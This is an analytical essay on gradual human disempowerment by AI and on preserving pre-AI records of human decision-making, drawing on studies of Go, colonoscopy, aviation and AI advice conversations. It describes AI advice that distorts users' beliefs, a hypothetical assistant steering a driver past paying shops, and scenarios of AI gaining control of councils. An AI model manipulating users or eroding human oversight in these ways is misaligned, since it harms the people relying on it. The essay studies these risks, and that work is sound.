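Legislators who wanted to write people's role in decisions into a rule would need to know what that role was before AI systems took part. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over one task after another because AI did it better or more cheaply, and those who refused would fall behind. People steer society deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because society can't run without their work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation. If it depended on taxes from AI profits instead, it would have less reason to listen to them. Losses in one area could also spread to others, for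 instance if companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to lobby for weaker laws. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. Because their argument is about what could happen, they want researchers to look for early signs of it.

### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three areas. The table lists the main ones, with the data that might exist from before AI. They give a historical figure only for labour's share of the economy, so the other entries in the last column are inferred.

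| Area | Proposed measure | Data from before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | About 60% in the United States for over a century |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, and AI spending that nobody supervises | Close to zero |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | Close to zero |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that people mainly create | Close to 100% |
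| Culture | How common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | Close to zero |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it | Old laws survive, so researchers can score them now |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy and security | Close to zero |
| Politics | How well democratic mechanisms influence what happens | Election results and laws survive, but there is no agreed measure |

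Labour's share of income has the best historical data, but it measures pay rather than decisions. A clerk who types in whatever a program recommends still earns a wage, so the share could stay at 60% while her influence disappeared. The share could also fall because of trade or weaker unions.

The entries near zero or 100% are not much more useful. We already know that people wrote all the novels in 1950. An archive would be more useful for finding out how well people used to decide and who could change the outcome, which we can't work out from the absence of computers. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that "we lack external reference points" for judging how well many of these systems serve people. They also say it is hard to see how much depends on society's need for human work, because nobody has ever seen a society without that need. Archives may not show this either, because people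 rarely write down what they take for granted.

### Share, quality and the power to overrule

A pre-AI record could include three quantities that people easily confuse. The human share of decisions is the fraction that people make. The quality of unaided decisions is how often people decide correctly without help from software. The power to overrule is people's ability to change an outcome, regardless of who made the original decision.

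Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a year, 700 easy to judge and 300 hard. In 1980, its loan officers decide all of them. By 2010, a scoring program decides the easy ones. The officers now have time to study which loans went bad, so they have become better at judging the hard ones. Managers can still reverse any decision. By 2030, a new law has given some of the easy applications back to the officers, but they have grown used to the program's recommendations and judge less well without them. The bank also no longer lets anyone reverse decisions the program makes by itself.

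| Quantity | 1980 | 2010 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications that officers decide | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Hard applications that officers judge correctly without help | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Applications whose outcome staff can change | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

In 2030 the officers are worse at their job and half of the applicants have nobody to appeal to. The fall in the human share between 1980 and 2010 did little harm by these measures. If the bank had recorded only the human share, 2030 would look like a partial recovery from 2010.

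The quality of decisions is hard to track over time because the difficulty of the cases can change. Suppose the bank's officers in 1980 judged 90% of 700 easy applications and 60% of 300 hard ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 81%. In 2010 they see only hard applications and judge 70% of them correctly. The bank's accuracy figure would fall from 81% to 70%, even though its officers had become better at judging hard applications. The bank could avoid this mistake by keeping a fixed set of old applications and asking officers to judge them every few years. It would still know only whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, not whether those it turned away would have.

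The power to overrule is even harder to assess. A manager may have the right to reverse any decision but only 30 seconds to look at each one. Counting reversals doesn't show whether managers can use this power effectively, because a year without any could mean that the program made no mistakes or that the managers had stopped checking.

### When "before AI" was

Lenders were using statistical credit scores decades before people could ask chatbots for advice, so a "pre-AI" record of lending that ended when chatbots arrived would describe officers who had worked alongside software for years. For the imaginary bank, the choice of baseline year reverses the conclusion. Officers decide 50% of applications in 2030, up from 30% in 2010 but down from 100% in 1980. The same problem arises outside lending, since Kulveit and colleagues note that algorithms already make some of the choices in product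 recommendation, trading and logistics.

A workable definition would end the pre-AI period for each kind of decision when software first began to make or recommend that decision. Under this definition the bank's baseline is 1980, although most people today would consider the scoring program too simple to call AI. A researcher who cared only about recent AI could use 2010 instead, but would have to say so. As with the fish in the bay, publishing the figures for every date would be better.

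### Go before and after AlphaGo

The board game Go has an unusually good archive. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) uses it to examine how professional players changed after computers overtook them. The data cover about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals in official matches between January 2014 and March 2020.

For each move, the researchers had a strong Go program choose its own move in the same position. The program then estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves, and the researchers subtracted one from the other:

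gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

On average, the players' moves in the archive gave a chance of winning about 3.5 percentage points lower than the program's moves would have, for example 48.5% instead of 52%. The median gap was 1.7 points, so a minority of poor moves accounts for much of the average.

The archive covers three periods, divided at March 2016 and October 2017. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and players could then study its moves but not the reasons for them. From October 2017, they could use open-source programs such as Leela Zero, which displayed how they rated each position and how they would answer other moves. Shin and colleagues report that players' decisions improved after they could see this reasoning, and that seeing AlphaGo's moves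 alone doesn't seem to have helped much.

In this case, professionals still made every move in their matches, so the human share of decisions stayed the same, but the quality of their decisions improved. Contact with AI therefore does not always weaken people's skills.

The comparison has no control group because every professional could use the new programs, so some of the improvement after 2017 might have had another cause. Players also imitated the same program that was used to rate their moves. A player who memorised the openings it rates highly would score well in those positions without understanding Go any better. This is a minor problem in a game, where good moves win matches, but it would be a serious one in lending, where people may reasonably reject a program's criteria for a good decision.

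Nobody could have scored the 2014 moves this way when the players made them. The archive became useful because it preserved each move with the exact position the player faced, so a better judge could evaluate it later. Few archives of human decisions are this complete. A loan file, for example, might hold the application and the decision but not what the officer learned by talking to the applicant.

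### Finding growths without AI

Doctors have compared their own performance before and after AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. A standard measure of performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial, so the AI was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations from roughly the three months before AI arrived with those from the days it was off in the three months after.

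Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors had come to rely on the AI and paid less attention on days without it.

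The study can't establish that AI was the cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits.

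The results with AI switched on strengthen these doubts. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. If the only change had been that doctors grew careless on days without AI, we would expect the rate on AI days to be higher than that earlier rate. A heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas, would explain why both rates were low. Advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

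Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same loss in a longer Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
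|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. They suggest that any loss of skill might be temporary, because when the researchers tested the Polish doctors, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped.

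This is plausible, but the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland could have gone undetected. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning during the trial. About 17 months passed on average between the first and last phases, and practice may have made up for any skill they lost by using AI. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

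*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. It is reasonable to treat the loss as possible but unproven. Researchers could investigate it only because the centres had kept records from before they introduced the AI, and because they still switched it off on some days.

### When the comparison group changes too

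The Polish figures also suggest how a shifted baseline could affect a well-designed trial. Researchers normally test medical AI by comparing examinations with and without AI over the same months. In the later period, the rate with AI was about 3 percentage points higher than the rate without it (25.3% against 22.4%), but about 3 points lower than the doctors' own unaided rate before AI was introduced.

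Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the patients differed between the two periods. Still, Budzyń and colleagues raise a good question about earlier trials, which reported that AI helped doctors find more adenomas. If doctors in those trials did worse than usual on days without AI, part of the reported benefit came from a decline in the comparison group. Detecting this would require figures from before the trials.

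The problem gets worse as people use AI more. Once every doctor in a hospital has trained with it, examinations done without AI will no longer show how well doctors would perform if they had never used it. Researchers may also struggle to find people willing to work without it. If those who agree are the ones who depend on it least, a trial would underestimate how much everyone else does. Recent archives may be unreliable too. Shin and colleagues used their measure to detect a professional who had cheated with AI in a match, so records from after 2016 don't necessarily show unaided play.

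### A baseline that stays fixed

One way to avoid a moving baseline is to measure every later change against the person as they were at the start. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) does this in a mathematical model of someone who takes advice from an AI. The AI can only talk, so the person always keeps the formal power to overrule it, but may use that power less and less. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and after a year can't find the way alone.

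The model tracks reliance, ε, which is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it changes as follows:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the latest advice builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If both are 0.1 and the driver starts with no reliance, he follows the advice 10% of the time after one round, 18% after two and about 24% after three. His reliance eventually levels off at 50%. If it never faded, it would approach 100%.

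Oberman defines the person's loss as the difference between two values:

loss = what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what he can now expect to achieve

Both comparisons use the goals he had at the start. Suppose the driver's trips were worth 100 points to him when he planned them himself. With the assistant they are worth 90, because it sends him past shops that pay for the traffic. Without it they would now be worth only 60, because he has forgotten the roads. The assistant's trips are therefore worth 30 points more than those he could plan now, but 10 fewer than those he used to plan. Using his original ability as a fixed baseline reveals this loss, much as the pre-AI figures did in Poland, whereas a comparison with his present ability would hide it.

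The model leaves out the forgetting, however. Oberman acknowledges that it always compares the person with his original self, "while unassisted competence degrades with disuse". This omission matters most for the remedies. In the model, regularly wiping the AI's memory can remove its incentive to make people more reliant. That might lead the driver to follow fewer directions, but it wouldn't teach him the roads again. Someone would have to test him without the assistant now to learn how well he would cope if it failed, because a record of his original ability wouldn't show this. Measuring how much he has lost would require both the test and the record.

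Oberman calls the equation for reliance a caricature, and the paper does not test it on real people. The equation's fixed baseline would also be hard to apply to later generations. Someone who grew up with the assistant never had an unassisted starting point, so researchers would have to take the baseline from older drivers or from records of how those drivers drove.

### Conversations with no earlier counterpart

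Some uses of AI may have no earlier record to draw on. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They did not count who made decisions. In one pattern, people asked what to write to a partner and apparently sent Claude's text word for word. Another Claude model rated each conversation on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

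| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that someone had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that someone had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

Milder problems were more common in personal matters. The researchers found a moderate or severe risk of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

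These rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one step of a human's, but one step on a four-step scale can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe". Actual harm is probably more common than the signs of it suggest, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow people over time.

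The study has no comparison from before AI, and one is hard to imagine because the study's design relies on conversations with Claude. Before AI, people asked friends, priests and fortune-tellers what to do, and some of that advice must have been worse than Claude's. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has the potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. To find out whether AI has made people more dependent, researchers would need to know how often human advisers used to confirm a delusion or dictate a letter, but such advice was mostly spoken and has left no archive.

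The researchers found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Even this one-year comparison was difficult because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Most of the record was gone, so the researchers had to use conversations that people had chosen to rate, and the rise may reflect a change in who gave ratings.

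Users also rated the risky conversations more favourably than average. If users like the advice that does them most harm, asking whether they are satisfied won't reveal a loss of independence. Not every lost ability matters, though. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. A doctor who misses growths when the AI is off is a more worrying case, at least if the AI sometimes fails.

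### What to save while people still decide

Norway's national register of colonoscopies, which Pedersen and colleagues used, is a good model for a record of human decisions. Doctors enter the reason for each examination, the quality of the preparation and what they found, all in a standard format. Anonymous numbers stand in for patients and doctors, and patients can opt out. These measures partly solve a problem that any archive of decisions would face, because the details that make a decision worth studying are often private.

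To capture all three quantities, a register would need to record what the person knew when deciding, what they decided, how it turned out, whether software had made a recommendation, and whether anyone could have changed the outcome and did. A count of decisions made "by a human" would not distinguish an officer who weighs an application from one who clicks "accept".

A register that starts today has the same weakness as the ten-year baseline for the Dogger Bank, because in many fields its first entries would already describe people who work with AI. In offices that haven't yet adopted AI, managers could ask staff to judge a fixed set of old cases without help, and keep both the cases and the answers. Later staff could judge the same cases, as long as nobody had shown them the results.

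Records of human decision-making should start early. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will soon replace it. If trainees stop learning to assess loans two years before the bank buys a program to do it, a baseline of human performance from the month before the program arrives will already be too low.

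## Whether a pre-AI record would hold as a standard

A register of human decisions could preserve what people used to decide, and how well, long after anyone remembered it. That doesn't mean later generations would judge their own position by it. The case for thinking they would has four premises:

1. As AI systems take over decisions, people will forget how much they once decided.
2. A record will remind them.
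3. The reminder will raise the level of human influence they demand.
4. The demand will last, and people will act on it.

All four premises have to be true for the plan to work. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 24%. Nobody appears to have tested the plan directly by showing people a record of human decisions from before AI and tracking what they wanted and did afterwards, so the evidence for each premise is indirect.

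### Whether people will forget

People may forget what life was like before AI partly because each step towards AI can be sensible and unmemorable. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux says that thousands or millions of reasonable delegations can leave no human really deciding anything. Kulveit and colleagues say this could happen while the economy grows. People might get richer as they lose their say over what the economy produces, which would give them little reason to look back.

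Preferences can also change quickly. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that after people talked to an AI about emotional or personal matters, they became more likely to choose AI over a human the next time, whichever they had chosen at first. They had probably not forgotten what it is like to talk to a friend. They had changed their minds about what AI could do, and they would have learned nothing new from a record of the past. The paper suggests that contact with supportive people might slow the shift, a remedy based on experience rather than information.

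Surveys give some reason to doubt that people are lowering their expectations yet. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. In it, 61% wanted more control over the use of AI in their lives, up from 55% a year earlier, although people had also become more familiar with AI. Adults under 30 interact with AI more than older people do, but 57% of them were highly concerned that it would make people worse at doing things on their own, compared with 46% of those aged 65 and over.

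However, even the youngest respondents spent most of their childhood without chatbots, so the survey can't show what people who have always had them will want. One respondent, a teacher in her forties, was worried about generational amnesia, though she didn't use the term. She wrote that adults who understand a world without AI need to pass on human skills to children.

### Whether a record will remind them

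The second premise is the easiest to believe, if a record exists and people read it. Latecomers would use the record to learn about the time before AI rather than to remember it. The difficulty is deciding what the record should include.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. These measure change well once AI is in use, but an override rate can't be measured before there is an AI to override. A pre-AI record would need some equivalent, such as how often city councillors changed a budget that officials had drafted.

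RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* comes closer to proposing a standing record. It is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions, in which a decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle the outcome if they agree. On a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form one. If AI systems took over three seats, they could settle every vote among themselves, and the two remaining people would need the agreement of at least one AI to settle any.

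RAND recommends that governments and organisations track how many humans these coalitions contain over time. It also recommends that policymakers consider minimum numbers of humans in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Such a record would show a loss of control that no single change made obvious, but it might not lead anyone to object.

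### Whether they will demand more

The comparison with ecology is weakest at the third premise. Almost everyone would like more fish in the bay, but few people want humans to make a larger share of all decisions. Someone who learns that clerks once worked out every payslip by hand may be glad that software now does it. If the record also shows that the clerks made more mistakes than the software does, it could lead people to demand less human involvement.

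For some decisions, though, people already have a standard that a record might support. In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 73% thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, 60% said the same about governing the country, and 47% about choosing juries. But 74% accepted at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather, and 70% in searching for fraud in benefit claims. The researchers asked what role AI should have, not what people used to decide themselves, so the answers don't show that these standards come from the past. People who reject AI's advice about God probably don't base that view on how its accuracy compares with that of priests.

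People may also judge a decision by its quality, as they would a service. In *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), 987 Americans said whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to decide welfare claims. The program cut the usual eight-week wait by one to six weeks but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. For the 506 who answered from their own point of view, each week saved made up for about 2.4 percentage points of lost accuracy.

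On average, then, these people were willing to give up human judgement for speed, even if it meant some more errors. A minority might still refuse the program however fast it was, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Still, a record of the number of claims that officials once decided would probably matter less to most of these people than figures on delays and mistakes.

### A hospital and a city council

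Suppose that in 2019 a hospital's doctors sorted all its patients by urgency, and recognised 85 of every 100 who needed urgent treatment. An AI system now recognises 93, without raising more false alarms. Going back to the old practice would mean missing eight more urgent patients in every hundred. The doctors made these decisions, and patients wanted them to, because nobody else could make them as well.

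The old record is still useful here as a minimum for quality. If a software update cuts the AI's score to 80, the hospital knows that its own doctors once did better. The record can also reveal worse results for one group of patients that don't show in the total. Suppose 20 of the 100 urgent patients are over 80 years old. The doctors recognised 18 of these and 67 of the other 80, while the AI recognises 15 and 78. The AI is better overall but worse for the oldest patients, and the hospital could ask a doctor to check their cases.

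Like the driver who relied on an assistant's directions, the hospital's present doctors need testing without the AI, in case it fails. RAND similarly recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. For this purpose, the 2019 figure is a standard for what doctors should be able to do, but it doesn't indicate how many patients they should see.

Suppose a city council held six meetings on its draft budget in 2019 and changed 40 of the 200 lines. This year an AI system wrote the draft, and the council held one meeting and changed two lines. The councillors still vote on the budget, but in effect the system sets it.

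Even if the new budget wastes less money, residents, unlike the hospital's patients, have lost the right to decide through elected councillors what the city should care about. Until somebody has decided that, there is no correct answer for the AI to find when the choice is between a library and a new road. The old record concerns that right to decide, so pointing to the AI's accuracy does not fully answer the objection that the council has given it away.

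But residents' right to a council that makes its own choices doesn't come from the record. They would still have that right if the 2019 council had also approved nearly everything its officials proposed, though the number of changes would then be a poor standard. The number could also fall for a good reason, such as a draft that already reflected what residents had asked for. The record is most useful as evidence that councillors once had the time and knowledge to write a different budget. RAND's measure would need the same care, since every decisive coalition on this council is still entirely human on paper.

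Both cases involve predictions and choices about values. Someone has to decide how many false alarms the hospital should accept in order to miss fewer urgent patients, which is partly a choice about values. The council needs a forecast of its tax revenue, and the AI may forecast that more accurately than people do. A useful record would separate the predictions from the value choices, so that nobody could cite a better forecast as a reason to let the AI choose between the library and the road.

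### Whether the demand will last

The fourth premise has two parts, and the argument can hold even if the first is false. People may get a rule passed even if they spend only a few months demanding more influence, and a rule with a fixed reference period can keep working after they lose interest.

Acting is harder. Americans say they want more control over AI, but 73% of those surveyed in 2025 would let it help them with everyday tasks at least a little. People can want both help and control, but this suggests that the wish for control won't stop them from using AI. In a statement quoted by The Next Web, Jeffrey Gottfried of the Pew Research Center similarly said of its 2026 survey that Americans are increasingly using chatbots while remaining highly sceptical of AI.

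Individuals can also do little alone. A patient might be able to ask for a doctor, but a resident who objects to the AI's budget needs the council to change how it works, just as the granddaughter needs her neighbours to fish less too.

### What happened with manual flying

Airline flying offers a precedent because autopilots have taken over most of a task that pilots once did by hand. Although it is one of the best-documented jobs in the world, the records of how much pilots still fly by hand are poor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, estimated that pilots used automated systems 90% of the time, but its officials admitted to auditors that no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that only two of the nine airlines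 the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

The evidence about skill was better. The auditors cite a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study that tested 30 experienced airline pilots on flying by hand with basic instruments. The pilots needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet the FAA's standards, but averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 depending on the manoeuvre. Yet 80% of them had said that they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, so their own accounts would have made a misleading record. The study had no comparable scores from an earlier generation, so it can't show how far skills had fallen.

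The main steps that American authorities took were these:

| Date | Step | Main grounds | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | FAA proposes a broad overhaul of crew training | Advice from a committee set up in 2004 | No, a proposal |
| August 2010 | Congress orders training in stalls and loss of control | A crash in February 2009 | Yes, on the FAA |
| January 2013 | FAA encourages airlines to promote manual flying | Flight data showing more manual handling errors | No |
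| November 2013 | FAA requires simulator training that includes manual arrivals and departures | The 2010 law and the crash | Yes, from 2019 |
| November 2022 | FAA issues guidance on controlling an aircraft's path | Studies of accidents and incidents | No |

The crash was Colgan Air flight 3407, whose captain responded wrongly to a stall warning. Everyone on board and one person on the ground died. According to FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), the agency had published its proposed reform a month earlier, but the crash led Congress to insist on part of it. The final rule kept the training for rare, dangerous situations and left most of the broader overhaul for later. It covered manual flying because pilots need that skill to prevent a stall.

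Accidents don't always bring quick action, either. AOPA's *FAA issues final rule on air carrier pilot training* quotes the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, as saying that some of the recommendations behind the rule came from accidents more than two decades old.

The flight data produced a weaker response. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) warned that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft, and encouraged airlines to give them more practice. Three years later, the auditors found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had done so. Two of the nine airlines they visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. The flight data included accidents too, so the comparison between records and accidents is not clean.

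None of these steps restored the old share of manual flying. In May 2017 the FAA seems to have advised airlines against setting quotas for it without supporting scientific evidence. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) instead calls for each pilot to be fully capable of flying by hand and for airlines to identify suitable opportunities to practise. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, found that pilots at three large airlines still flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average.

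The FAA seems right to have chosen a standard based on skill, which prepares pilots for automation failures. RASG-PA credits new cockpit technology with reducing the rate of fatal accidents, although better training and air traffic control probably helped. A rule that brought back the hand-flying of the 1960s could therefore have led to more deaths.

This is encouraging for the hospital, which could likewise require its doctors to stay competent without having them decide every case. It is less so for the council, because aviation regulators acted most firmly after a visible disaster, and a council that approves a competent budget without reading it may never cause one. The record would then have to make people notice the loss, as crashes did in aviation, and there is little evidence from manual flying that records alone can do this.

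### A study that would test the whole argument

Researchers could test all four premises in a city whose council and hospital both use AI and have good records from before they did. They would randomly assign residents to two groups. Both would see this year's figures on who makes decisions and how accurate the results are. One group would also see the same figures for 2019, while the control group would see this year's broken down by district, so that both spent about as long reading. The researchers would then measure each step:

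| Step | Council | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the past | How many budget lines did councillors change in 2019? | What share of patients did doctors sort themselves in 2019? |
| Sense of normal | How many would they change in an ordinary year? | What share would they sort in an ordinary year? |
| Standard | Below what number is the council no longer doing its job? | Below what share would you find the service unacceptable? |
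| Action | Submits a comment on the next budget | Asks for a doctor to review the AI's decision, when offered the choice |

Using both cases would help show why a standard had moved. If the history made participants demand more from the council but not from the hospital, they would seem to be distinguishing a right to decide from the quality of the result. If it raised both standards equally, even though participants knew the AI was better at triage, they might be favouring past practice because they had seen the old figures, whether or not it was worth restoring.

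The study would need about 400 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect on the standard (d = 0.2). If 40% dropped out within a year, it would have to start with about 670 in each. Detecting an effect on action would take more people because action is rarer. For example, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share who comment on the budget would take about 1,140 per group. However, the researchers could count comments from the council's files, even for people who had stopped answering surveys.

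After a year, the researchers would ask the same questions again before showing anyone the figures a second time. Suppose that in the first round, the group that saw the historical record said councillors should change at least 20 lines, and the control group said 10. A year later, with the AI doing more of the work, the answers are 18 and 5. Both standards have fallen, but the gap has grown from 10 lines to 13, so the record has helped the first group keep its standard. If that group had instead fallen to 6, the gap would be only 1 line, and almost none of the effect would remain.

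A year is too short to produce a generation that never saw the old council at work. The nearest substitutes would be people who had just moved to the city or just reached voting age, and the researchers should recruit enough of both to analyse them separately. They would also need a second trial to test whether institutions respond, since a council may ignore a few hundred residents who have changed their minds. In that trial, the researchers would randomly select half of a large group of councils, require them to print the 2019 figures beside every new budget, and check whether they then gave their members more time and made more changes of their own.
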